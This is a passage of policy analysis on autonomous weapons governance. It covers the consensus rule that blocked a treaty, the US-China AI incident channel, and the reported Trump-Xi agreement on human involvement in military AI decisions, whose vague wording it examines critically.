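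Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and others judged the result more kindly. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement", while admitting that the glass might be half empty. But there is no real dispute that most governments wanted a treaty and that the consensus rule let a few prevent it. One defence of the rule is that a ban Russia and the United States refused to join would not bind two of the countries most likely to use the weapons. But the rule also lets the countries with the most to gain from autonomous weapons decide when everyone else may have rules about them. Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue one elsewhere.

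In September, the United States and China, the two strongest military powers, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he thought would constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

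The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is the main evidence for the agreement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained it. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

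An agreement like this could be reciprocal, with each power giving up a weapon it fears in the other's hands. But Bessent's wording makes it hard to tell what either has given up. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A country could meet the last version by having one general approve a campaign in which thousands of drones chose their own targets. The Russian drone attack that killed Tetiana Bubynets would also be allowed, because one drone is not a major operation and a person had picked the gas station.
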